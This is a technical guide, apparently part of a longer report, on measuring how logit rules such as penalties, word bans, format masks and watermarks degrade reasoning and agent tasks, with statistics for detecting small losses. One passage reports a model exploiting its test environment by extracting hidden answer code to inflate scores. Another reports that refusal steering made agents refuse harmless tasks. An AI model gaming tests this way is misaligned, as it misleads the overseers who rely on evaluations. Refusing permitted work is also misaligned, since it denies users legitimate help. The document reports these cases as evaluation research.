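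An error rate of 18% is a serious problem when the judge looks for the first correct thought among many. If a response has ten thoughts, all wrong, and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.818¹⁰, or about 87%. Errors within a response are probably related, so the true figure should be lower, but false alarms could still account for part of the finding that over 70% of wrong responses contained a correct thought.

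Judge errors also shrink real differences. Suppose a share s of the traces is sound. If the judge accepts sound traces with probability q₁ and rejects flawed ones with probability q₀, the share it accepts will be

m = s · q₁ + (1 − s) · (1 − q₀)

When two conditions have different values of s, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by J = q₁ + q₀ − 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. At 82.9% and 81.8%, J is about 0.65, so a true loss of five points is measured as 3.2 points, and an evaluator needs more than twice as many traces to detect it.

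Worse, the judge may make different errors in the two conditions. Suppose 40% of traces are sound with or without a rule, but the rule makes flawed traces read more smoothly, so the judge wrongly accepts 23% of them instead of 18%. The rule will then appear to improve the reasoning by three percentage points.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects for known error rates by solving the formula for s:

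s = (m + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The correction can make a comparison less accurate if q₀ and q₁ come from only one of the conditions. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, because J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. A logit rule changes the text the judge reads, so evaluators need to measure the judge's errors separately with and without the rule.

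### Corrupting one step

To test whether the answer follows from the trace, an evaluator can damage the trace and see whether the answer changes. This test doesn't need a judge. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, took traces that led to right answers and changed one step, for example from "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32". They deleted everything after that step and measured how much the model's confidence in the right answer fell.

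Confidence here is a margin M, the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit of any other. (For answers of several tokens, they used only the first.) The measure, called normalized logit difference decay or NLDD, is the percentage by which the margin falls:

NLDD = 100 · (M_clean − M_corrupt) / |M_clean|

If the margin drops from 8 to 2, NLDD is 75. If it rises from 8 to 10, NLDD is −25, which means the model became more confident after the corruption. The paper first divides each margin by a constant that reflects how spread out the model's logits are, but the constant cancels out.

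On GSM8K, NLDD was about 96 for both Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, so their answers depended heavily on the written steps. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles with invented words, Gemma-2-9B got 99% right with an NLDD of −52.5. A model like this evidently doesn't need its written steps to solve these puzzles, so a logit rule could ruin the steps without lowering the score.

The researchers also report that the effect peaks 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, and that later steps add little. The peak varies more across individual models, coming at step 5 of 8 for one model on GSM8K and at the last of 16 steps for two models on PrOntoQA. An evaluator should therefore corrupt steps at several positions instead of relying on a fixed cut-off.

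Because the later steps are deleted, a fall in confidence could come from the missing text rather than the error. A low NLDD is also ambiguous, since the steps before the corrupted one may already have been enough to support the answer. Cutting some traces at the same point without adding an error would help separate these effects. The study used 100 examples per task and models of up to 9 billion parameters, and it didn't test any logit rules. To apply the method to a logit rule, an evaluator can corrupt traces written with and without the rule, then measure the margins with the rule off, since it would otherwise change the logits being compared.

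### When the reasoning continues after its end marker

Trace length is the easiest property to measure, but it can be very misleading. Many reasoning models write a special marker between their reasoning and their answer. Some software saves tokens by forcing this marker early, which amounts to masking every other token at that step.

Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that when the ‹/think› marker is forced, the model sometimes keeps reasoning in the answer and later writes a second marker itself. They tested two early-exit methods, which force the marker once trial answers look confident or consistent. Averaged over five benchmarks, a second marker appeared in 23% to 34% of QwQ-32B's responses and 16% to 28% of R1-Distill-14B's, but in fewer than 3% for two other models. On MATH-500, R1-Distill-14B never wrote a second marker when it had ended its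 reasoning naturally.

The text before the second marker looks like ordinary reasoning. When R1-Distill-14B wrote a second marker on AIME under DEER, one of the methods, it produced a median of 4,674 tokens and 22 uses of "wait" before that marker, then 463 tokens and no uses of "wait" after it.

With DEER's early exit, QwQ-32B's official reasoning trace shrank from an average of 4,868 tokens to 2,707, a cut of 44%. But its answers grew from 636 tokens to 2,282, so the total fell by only 9%. Accuracy went from 83.1% to 83.2%. Much of the reasoning had moved into the answer, so an evaluator who counted only the official trace might wrongly conclude that almost half the reasoning was unnecessary.

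Banning the second marker doesn't solve this. On R1-Distill-14B, the ban lengthened the average answer from 1,252 to 2,189 tokens and lowered accuracy from 73.3% to 69.4%. Evaluators should count all the output tokens and also read a few answers from start to finish, because a loop can lengthen a response without adding any reasoning.

### How reliable step-level graders are

Reading thousands of traces by hand is impractical, so researchers use models that grade each step. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a demanding test of these graders. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labeling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems, all written by leading models of the time. They counted a step as wrong if it contained an error or relied on an earlier error.

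The table shows results for six of the 29 graders. The score, balanced F1, combines accuracy on correct items with accuracy on incorrect ones, so a grader that approves everything gets 0 and random guessing gets 50.

| Grader | Marking every step | Finding the first error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
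| Qwen3-32B | 51.8 | 26.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 | 2.5 |

The weak graders failed mostly by marking nearly every step correct. With such a grader, harmful and harmless logit rules would both appear to leave the reasoning intact.

Several graders can do better than one. In *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), three copies of gpt-oss-120B graded the same solutions independently and then discussed their findings. The group scored 82.3, compared with about 69 for its best single member and 73.7 for Claude Opus 4.6. A majority vote did much worse than discussion because graders rarely flagged exactly the same step.

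These scores may overstate how well graders do on long reasoning traces. The Hard2Verify solutions average about nine steps, while the AIME 2026 traces that the jury's developers analyzed from another model averaged about 154. On DeltaBench, which has longer traces, the three-member jury scored only 61.5. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found a similar problem in records of models using tools, where graders were 11 to 22 points less accurate at finding the first error in the longest quarter of the records.

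Graders also find fault with traces that reach the right answer. In the AIME 2026 analysis, a jury of four other models flagged 97% of the traces with wrong answers and about a third of those with right answers. Some of the flagged traces with right answers probably contain real mistakes that didn't affect the answer, but nobody compared the jury's findings with human labels on these traces, so the share of false alarms is unknown. A count of flagged steps is therefore only meaningful when compared with the unmodified model's count.

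### Comparing pairs of traces blind

An evaluator can start with about 50 questions and read two traces for each, one with the rule and one without. Half could be questions where the answer flipped, and the rest could be chosen at random from those where both answers were right, since the score doesn't show damage there. The evaluator should report the two groups separately because flips are much rarer in normal use than in this sample.

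Someone who won't do the grading should remove the labels, shuffle the traces and give each one a code. Graders should see one trace at a time. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) found that inserting a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" between two answers made reasoning models favor the second. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) includes this as a standard test of judges. A ban on reflection words removes such phrases, so a judge may respond to their absence rather than to the reasoning. To check for this, the evaluator can delete those words from copies of both traces and see whether the verdicts change.

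The error list should be final before anyone reads a trace. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) used incorrect derivations, calculation errors, missing steps, contradictions and formatting problems. For logit rules, it makes sense to separate formatting from reasoning and add two types of error:

| Error | When to mark it |
|---|---|
| Abandoned thought | The model leaves an approach with no result and no reason |
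| Contradiction | A step conflicts with an earlier one that still stands |
| Invalid or missing step | A conclusion doesn't follow from what came before |
| Calculation error | The method is right but a number is wrong |
| Answer mismatch | The final answer differs from the result in the trace |

The graders' instructions need a rule for silent corrections. Models often keep checking their work without the usual words, so a model that can't write "wait" may change x = 12 to x = 13 without comment. If graders mark this as a contradiction, the ban will seem to cause incoherence even when the model has fixed a mistake.

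Two people should grade all 100 traces separately, settle their disagreements, and only then compare their labels with the automatic judge's. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) is a partial example. Its author first tested the judge on 200 solutions with known labels. The judge found the exact first error in 85 of the 100 flawed solutions and cleared 97 of the 100 clean ones. The author then audited 30 of the experiment's own traces blind. This second check is needed because the known solutions may be easier to grade, but 30 traces are too few for a precise estimate. If the judge agreed with a person on 26 of 30, its true agreement rate could be about 70% to 95%.

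With 50 human-graded traces per condition, the evaluator can estimate q₁, q₀ and J for each condition, then use the judge to grade the remaining traces. If J is low or clearly differs between the conditions, the human grades are better evidence than thousands of automatic ones.

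## Test long tasks, where small losses can multiply

Many models now work as agents. They call tools such as web search or a file editor, read the results and decide what to do next, often for dozens or hundreds of steps.

### When every step must succeed

In the simplest model, each step succeeds independently with the same probability p, and a single error ruins the task. The probability of completing n steps is pⁿ. At p = 0.99, an agent completes 36.6% of 100-step tasks. If a logit rule lowers p to 0.985, it completes 22.1%. On a test of single steps, the same rule lowers the score by half a percentage point, which most evaluators would dismiss as noise.

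The model also gives the length H at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive it as

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s at 0.5, H falls under the rule from 69 steps to 46. A half-point drop in per-step accuracy shortens H by a third here because it raises the error rate by half, from 1% to 1.5%. The same drop from 0.90 to 0.895 shortens H only from 6.6 steps to 6.2, so a small rise in errors shortens H more for reliable agents.

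### Repairs, shared causes and critical steps

Real agents often repair their mistakes. For example, when a program fails its tests, the agent can read the error message and try again. If the agent repairs a share r of its errors, the rate of unrepaired errors is (1 − p)(1 − r).

| Errors repaired | Success over 100 steps, p = 0.99 | Success over 100 steps, p = 0.985 | Length completed half the time |
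|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 22.1% | 69 → 46 steps |
| 50% | 60.6% | 47.1% | 138 → 92 steps |
| 90% | 90.5% | 86.1% | 693 → 462 steps |

With 90% of errors repaired, the loss over 100 steps is 4.4 points instead of 14.5. But the task length the agent can complete half the time still falls by a third in every row.

A rule can also reduce the repair rate, r. If p stays at 0.99 and r falls from 90% to 80%, unrepaired errors double and success over 100 steps falls from 90.5% to 81.9%. A ban on reflection words might do this if it stopped the agent from checking its work. A test of single steps would miss the change because first attempts would be as accurate as before.

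Some steps matter more than others. Reading the wrong file usually wastes a little time, but deleting it may end the task. Suppose only 10 of 100 steps are critical and errors elsewhere do no harm. With a 1% error rate at every step, the agent succeeds 90% of the time. If a rule raises the average error rate to 1.5%, success stays at 90% when all the extra errors fall on harmless steps, but drops to 54% when they all fall on the critical ones.

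Errors also share causes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, describes GPT-5's results on tasks that take a skilled person 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs each task six times, so if every run had an independent 50% chance of success, only 1.6% of tasks would end in six successes. An agent that doesn't know how to do a task will fail with or without a small loss of accuracy per step, so the simple model can exaggerate the harm.

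### A format mask that stopped agents from using tools

There appear to be no published tests of repetition penalties, word bans or logit steering on agent tasks such as software repair or web browsing. Watermarks have had little more testing in agents. *WorldMark* (2026) tests them in agents that store memories as a graph, and notes that earlier evaluations didn't examine interactive agents.

Format masks are the exception. In *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) investigated a production agent that had stopped using its tools. They tested six open models with 20 to 397 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, on business research tasks that required outside information, such as checking whether a company is legitimate. They ran each model for five rounds in each of three conditions, keeping the prompts and tool definitions the same.

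Every model called a tool in every run when it had tools and no mask. When the researchers also required JSON output, the open models never called a tool, but GPT-5.4 mini still called one every time. When they required JSON but provided no tools, 80% to 100% of the outputs were valid JSON, depending on the model and the software that ran it.

Li and colleagues traced the cause in SGLang, a program for running models. Qwen models begin a tool call with the character "<", but a JSON object has to begin with a brace, so the mask blocked the call at the first token. JSON does allow "<" inside a quoted string, although the paper treats it as impossible anywhere, but there it would be ordinary text and wouldn't call a tool. The result doesn't contradict the proof by Nguyen and colleagues, which applies only if the mask allows the right answer.

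Setting the interface to require a tool call made no difference. Neither did further training on up to 6,000 examples, since the mask applies after the model computes its logits. Some outputs contained empty lists, and one had "Simulated Web Search Results" in a field meant for real results. In others, the model wrote that a search was necessary but did not run one. The outputs were still valid JSON, so a developer who monitored only validity would have missed these failures.

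The researchers fixed the problem by splitting the task in two. The agent first used its tools with no mask, then wrote its answer under the mask with no tools. Success rose from 0% to 100%, but the fix required an extra round of generation. However, a run counted as successful if it included a tool call and valid JSON, whether or not the answer was right. The experiment is strong evidence about one way of configuring the software, but it provides little evidence about small losses that build up, because before the fix the agent failed at its first step.

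Masks that apply only to the tool call also cause problems. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that if a mask allows only the names of ten tools, the model can't decline to call one. Its test used the same prompt in three conditions: a free answer of up to 256 tokens, a free answer cut off after the first line, and a masked first line. Comparing the masked line with the short free answer separates the effect of the mask from the effect of having no room to reason.

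A tool call can fail even when the function name is valid. In *Brief Is Better* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model that had 32 tokens for reasoning got 63.5% of calls right when the software forced a valid function name. All of its failures were in the arguments, the values that the model passes to the function. A method that guided the choice of function through the prompt scored 83.0%. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gap between the two methods was only 1.5 points. The software inserted the forced name as fixed text, which may have disturbed what the model wrote next, so a mask that lets the model generate the name itself might do less damage.

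### The closest evidence on other rules

The closest experiment to a test of repetition penalties acted on an agent's commands instead of its tokens. *SWE-smith* (2025) tried to stop SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open model that repairs software, from repeating the same command. The agent received a warning after four or six repeats, depending on the command. If the repetition continued, the software resampled the next action up to ten times until it got a different one. Repetition fell, but success rates did not improve substantially. Repetition may be a symptom of being stuck, in which case suppressing it won't help the agent find a solution.

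The effect of a token penalty on tool calls has to be inferred from its effect on JSON, the format tool calls often use. Hollows found that JSON was valid 97% of the time with no penalty and 95.5% with a multiplicative penalty of 1.1. If that small difference is real and an agent needs 20 valid calls with one attempt at each, it would succeed on 54% of tasks without the penalty and 40% with it. One independent retry per call would raise those rates to 98% and 96%. But retries may not be independent, because the penalty still applies to the same brackets and commas.

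The closest evidence on steering again comes from activations rather than logits. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), steering agents more strongly toward refusing harmful requests lowered their success rates and made them refuse harmless tasks more often.

Some watermarks for agents act on whole actions, partly to keep errors from building up. With *AgentMark* (2026), the agent lists possible next actions and a probability for each, and the watermark affects only how the software draws from that list. The draw preserves the listed probabilities, but the agent might choose actions with different probabilities if it didn't have to list them. *LoRo-Mark* (2026), which proposes a competing method, compared AgentMark and another watermark with an unwatermarked agent on 100 tasks in each of three domains. It reports that existing methods reduced performance to varying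 degrees.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues found that the error rate can rise during a task, whereas the simple model assumes it is constant. They gave language models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the prompt named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

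Nearly all the models got the first step right. But by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B answering without a reasoning trace, had made an error in more than half of its runs. To find out why, the researchers replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with a chosen mix of right and wrong ones, then checked whether the model updated the total correctly at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more likely the model was to make another. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history, but earlier errors still made them less accurate.

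Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. A logit rule that disrupts the reasoning might bring the problem back, although nobody seems to have tested this. An evaluator could let a model write its first 50 turns under the rule, switch the rule off, and check whether later turns are less accurate than they are after 50 turns written without the rule. The running total is a convenient first test for repetition penalties, because the model has to reuse the same ten digits on every turn.

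The best models of 2025 could handle much longer tasks. GPT-5 performed 2,176 additions in a single response with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. Under the simple model, 80% success over 2,176 steps implies about one error in 10,000 steps. A rule that doubled this error rate would lower success to 64%, although accuracy on a single step would still round to 100%.

### What time horizons can measure

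METR's time horizon is a widely cited measure of success on longer, more realistic tasks. METR times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, then fits a curve relating an agent's success rate to the time people took. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long the agent runs.

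The gap between agents' 50% and 80% horizons is wider than it would be if they failed at a constant rate per hour of human work. At a constant rate, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which drew on METR's data file in October 2026, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the figures are 17.4 and 3.1 hours.

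A likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty, so success declines more gradually than the simple model predicts. Suppose a rule shortens an agent's 50% horizon by a third. With a constant error rate, success on tasks at the old horizon would fall from 50% to 35%. On a curve like METR's, with a sixfold gap between the two horizons, success would fall to about 42%.

Time horizons are too imprecise to measure a small side effect. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. An analysis by METR (2026) identifies the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty, which is a good reason to compare the two conditions on identical tasks. Converting success rates into hours can also distort a comparison. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that difficulty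 for AI barely changed as human completion time rose from 2 to 30 minutes. For a model in that range, a slight loss of ability could look like a large drop in horizon.

The test is becoming inadequate for the strongest agents. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the task set behind these figures. It also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure in the full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

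Cheating also makes long-task results harder to interpret. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited the test environment, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours with cheating runs counted as failures, 71 hours with them excluded, and over 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. A logit rule that made honest solutions harder could lead an agent to cheat more often and so raise its apparent success rate. Evaluators should therefore decide how to score cheating before they start, and report how often it occurs with and without the rule.

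### Success in every repeat

A user who relies on an agent every day needs it to succeed consistently. Pass@k doesn't measure this, since one success in k attempts is enough. A stricter measure, which the customer-service benchmark τ-bench calls pass^k, counts only the cases where all k attempts succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

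where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Six successes in eight runs give a pass^4 of 15/70, or 21%. The evaluator averages this over all tasks.

Pass^k can show harm that the average success rate doesn't show. Suppose an agent always solves 60 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 40. With a logit rule, it always solves 50, solves each of another 20 half the time, and never solves the remaining 30. The average success rate is still 60%, but pass^4 falls from 60% to about 51%.

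### Running a paired agent test

The two conditions need the same tasks, starting files, tools and limits. Final success alone gives little information per run, so it is useful to also record what happened during the run.

| Record | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Tool calls | Number of calls, and the share with a valid format, the right tool and correct arguments |
| First error | Step number and type of the first mistake that affects the task |
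| Recovery | Share of such mistakes that the agent repairs, and the steps each repair takes |
| Steps used | Counted separately for successes and failures, with the share of runs that hit the limit |
| Cost | All tokens, including reasoning and failed calls, plus any tool fees |
| Reliability | Average success and pass^k over the same number of repeats |

The number of calls belongs in the first row because an agent can avoid invalid calls by making none. Cost per successful task is often more informative than cost per run, since an agent that gives up early has a low cost per run.

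Once two runs diverge, their files and search results differ too. To compare them at a particular step, an evaluator can use the replay design in *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026). That study reran an agent's recorded steps up to a chosen point, inserted a message meant to help, and let the agent finish. In runs that had originally succeeded, every method of steering lowered the average score. To test a logit rule, an evaluator can switch on the rule at the chosen point instead of inserting a message. Some replays should continue without the rule, because a run that succeeded once may fail by chance when repeated.

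Replay is less suitable for a frequency penalty, because the penalty grows as the text gets longer. Suppose each tool call contains ten quotation marks, the penalty is only 0.02 per use, and the software counts tokens from the agent's whole history. The quotation mark's logit falls by 1 after five calls and by 10 after 50. If the best unused token was originally 6 logits behind, greedy decoding would produce valid calls until about the 30th and then start to fail. An evaluator who tested only five calls would measure perfect accuracy, and pⁿ would wrongly predict perfect accuracy at any length.

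Some software may instead restart the count each time the agent calls the model, which keeps the penalty mild in short tool calls. The evaluator therefore needs to find out what the software counts and include some tasks as long as the longest ones users will give the agent.

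## Use enough questions and samples to see a small loss

Agent tests tend to be small because long tasks are expensive to run. The competition exams behind many published results on reasoning are small too. If a study on such a test reports "no significant drop", the intervention may be harmless, or the test may have been too small to show the harm. An evaluator can tell these apart by working out how large a loss the test could have detected.

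### What 30 problems can show

A model that solves a problem 70% of the time will fail it on some runs, so its exam score varies even if nothing about the model changes. The amount of variation depends on v, the average of p(1 − p) over the problems, where p is the model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt. With n problems and K runs in each condition, the 95% margin on the difference between two scores is

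margin = 1.96 · √(2v / (n · K))

If a rule has no effect on these problems, the measured difference will fall within this margin 95% of the time.

The largest possible v is 0.25, which occurs when the model has an even chance of solving each problem. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran R1-Distill-Qwen-7B ten times on AIME 2024. Its scores had a standard deviation of 6.3 points, which implies a more typical v of about 0.12. AIME has 30 problems, so with five runs in each condition the margin is about 8 points at a v of 0.12 and 11 points at 0.25. Changes of two or three points, like most of those in NoWait's main AIME results, can't establish harm or safety. The losses of 13 points or more in smaller models exceed both margins.

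Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. That is a sensible minimum, but at a v of 0.12 it only narrows the margin to about 5.5 points. Narrowing it to 2 points would take about 77 runs per condition. Both conditions should also run on the same machines, because the same 7-billion-parameter model's AIME scores differed by up to 6 points across five computing clusters.

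The researchers then retested models that other teams had published after training R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B further with reinforcement learning. Most of the reported gains were too small to distinguish from noise. DeepScaleR was the clear exception, scoring 37.0% on AIME 2024 against 28.7% for the original model.

An evaluator can't use one model's margin for another, because some models' scores vary far more between runs than others. *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of counting objects in images, ran every model three times before comparing any of them. The standard deviation ranged from 0.19 points for GPT-6 Astra in one condition to 2.47 for Kimi K3 in another.

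### Noise from the choice of questions

The margin above covers only the noise from sampling the model's answers, so it applies just to those 30 problems. Most evaluators want to know about problems in general, and a rule that does no harm on one set might do harm on another. More runs of the same problems can't remove the noise that comes from the choice of problems.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that covers both. If both conditions have the same v, the standard error of the difference is

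SE = √((ω² + 2v / K) / n)

Here ω² is the variance of the rule's true effect across questions. If that effect has a standard deviation of 10 points across AIME problems, the 95% margin of error on 30 problems will be 3.6 points even with unlimited runs.

In Miller's example, a 198-question test compares two moderately similar models. Increasing the samples per question from one to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from about 13 points to 7.5. Unlimited samples would reduce it only to about 6.6, so after ten samples per question, money is better spent on new questions.

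Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the noise from sampling answers (sampling noise) and from the choice of questions (question noise) on many benchmarks. Sampling noise was usually larger when two models answered the same questions. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant if the analysis treats their scores as unrelated. Comparing them problem by problem and averaging many samples lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. Wang also warns against error bars based only on reruns of a test, because they leave out question noise.

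Miller advises against changing the temperature to avoid sampling noise, for example by using greedy decoding. If the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions, greedy decoding makes every answer consistently right or consistently wrong, which triples the variance between questions. The total variance is then the same as with one ordinary sample per question, and repeated runs can no longer reduce it. Greedy runs are still useful for finding the first token flip.

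Related questions also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. DROP has several questions about each passage, and when Miller accounted for this, the standard error on real model results was three times as large. The same correction applies when a recall test includes several wordings of the same question.

### Counting lost and gained answers

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with and without a rule. The rule turns 60 right answers wrong and 45 wrong answers right. These 105 changes lower accuracy by only 1.5 points.

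A paired comparison uses only those flips, because the other 895 questions have the same result in both conditions. With b answers lost and c gained,

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 15 / √105 ≈ 1.5

A two-sided test at the 5% level requires a z of at least 1.96, so this fall isn't significant. If the model had lost 20 answers and gained 5, accuracy would have fallen by the same 1.5 points, but z would be 3, which is strong evidence of harm. A published score doesn't distinguish these cases, so the evaluator needs the result for each question.

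The 95% interval in the first case runs from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 0.5, a margin of about 2 points either way. If the model gets about 60% right and the evaluator treats the two runs as separate groups, the margin grows to 4.3 points. With several samples per question, the evaluator can compare the model's average score on each question instead of counting flips.

This calculation is McNemar's test, from 1947. In *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues recommend an exact version that also works when there are few flips. They have released code that runs it on the output of a popular evaluation program.

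### How many flips are normal

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, introduced answer flips as a measure of how compression changes a model. They compared models with lower-precision versions of the same models. Accuracy on seven benchmarks stayed within 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. On GSM8K, where the model writes out several steps, 12% to 30% of answers flipped, compared with 2% to 4% on TriviaQA.

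Gains and losses can nearly cancel even though there are more ways to be wrong than right. Dutta and colleagues found that models are less confident in their wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes those more often. With one 4-bit quantization method, Llama-2-70B changed 5.0% of its right answers on MMLU and 13.2% of its wrong ones. MMLU questions have four options, so a changed wrong answer has at least a one in three chance of becoming right. A logit rule that disturbs answers at random could leave a score unchanged in the same way.

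But answers also flip between two runs of the same model. Kübler and colleagues measured this on 25,282 questions with Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 0.

| Version | Answers that flipped | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, second run | 1.3% | 0.0 |
| Unmodified, different hardware | 2.7% | +0.1 |
| 8-bit floating-point numbers | 8.7% | 0.0 |
| 8-bit attention cache | 9.0% | −0.8 |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | −1.7 |

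The first two rows come from tiny rounding differences. The next two have almost the same flip rate, but only the version with the 8-bit cache was worse. It lost roughly 1,240 answers and gained 1,040, which gives a z of about 4.2. Because a flip rate only measures how much a model's answers changed, we have to compare losses with gains to see whether they got worse.

With sampling, the normal flip rate can be much higher. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, ran Qwen2.5-7B twice at a temperature of 0.7 on 40 hard problems, and the two runs were both right or both wrong on only 31 of them. The 105 flips in the earlier example would mean little if two unmodified runs differed on 100 questions. But if those runs differed on only 13, the rule would be changing many answers, even though its net effect was small.

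Researchers who study compression now routinely count flips. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) gathered 1,707 comparisons from public records and found a median flip rate of 12%, about five times the median change in accuracy. Some answers had flipped in 128 of the 145 comparisons where the two scores were identical. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) counts flips in individual tokens across 802 altered models. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a study that subtracts the flips caused by restarts and batch changes before it reports an effect. The same subtraction would suit studies of logit rules.

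### How many questions a small loss takes

For a paired test with one answer per question in each condition, the number of questions needed is approximately

n = 7.85 · f / d²

where f is the share of answers that flip and d is the true difference to detect. The constant gives an 80% chance of a significant result in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

| Answers that flip | 1-point difference | 2-point difference | 3-point difference |
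|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,920 | 980 | 440 |
| 10% | 7,850 | 1,960 | 870 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,920 | 1,740 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many questions. If 10% of answers flip between right and wrong, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 1,960 questions. That is more than GSM8K's test set contains and about 65 times as many as a year's two AIME exams contain together.

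The number of questions needed depends more on the flip rate than on how hard the questions are. In Singh's data, typical flip rates were 14% on MMLU and 4.8% on GPQA, so MMLU needs nearly three times as many questions, although GPQA is harder. These rates come from compressed models, so anyone evaluating a logit rule should measure its flip rate in a pilot with a few hundred questions.

Leaving out questions whose results never flip between repeated runs can shorten the test. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B ten times on MMLU-Pro at a temperature of 0.3, and the result never changed on 5,604 questions. Dropping these nearly halved the benchmark but kept 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit weights. This is riskier for logit rules, because a ban or a format mask can break an answer that the model otherwise always gets right, so the test should keep a random sample of the stable questions.

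### Set the largest acceptable loss first

Showing that a rule is safe takes a different test from showing that it does harm. In a non-inferiority test, the evaluator first chooses the largest acceptable loss, m. The rule passes if the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval for the loss is below m.

In the example with 60 losses and 45 gains, the measured loss is 1.5 points and the upper end of the confidence interval is about 3.2. If m is 3 points, the intervention fails the rule, even though the ordinary test found no significant drop. The data are too weak to show either that the intervention does harm or that it is safe at that margin.

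If a rule truly does no harm and 10% of answers flip, the test needs about 1,550 questions to give the rule an 80% chance of passing when m is 2 points. If the rule lowers the score by 1 point, the test needs about 6,200 questions, because it then has to distinguish a loss of 1 point from a loss of 2. Singh publishes similar sample sizes for equivalence tests, which must rule out a gain as well as a loss. However, the formula behind them gives 80% power in only one direction, and a full equivalence test needs about 39% more questions.

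The right value of m depends on the product. A two-point loss may be acceptable for a chatbot that answers single questions, but a loss of half a point per step may be too much for an agent that needs 100 correct steps in a row. If 2% of answers flip, ruling out a half-point loss takes about 4,900 questions.

The evaluator also has to choose m before seeing the results. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) reports that its 3-point margin was chosen after the results were known. Two of its model sizes missed the 5% threshold with p at 0.051, so a slightly wider margin would have let them pass. A wide margin can also make the test too easy. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, set a margin of 10 points to match its difficulty bands. Four models showed detectable differences between the two languages, of up to 4.8 points, and still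 passed as equivalent. A margin that wide may be reasonable for checking a translation, but few developers would accept a rule that lowers scores by nearly 5 points.

Singh audited 16 claims from papers, model cards and vendors' documentation that a compressed model was as good as the original. They may well be true, but none of these sources set a numerical margin in advance or released the per-question results readers need to check the claims.

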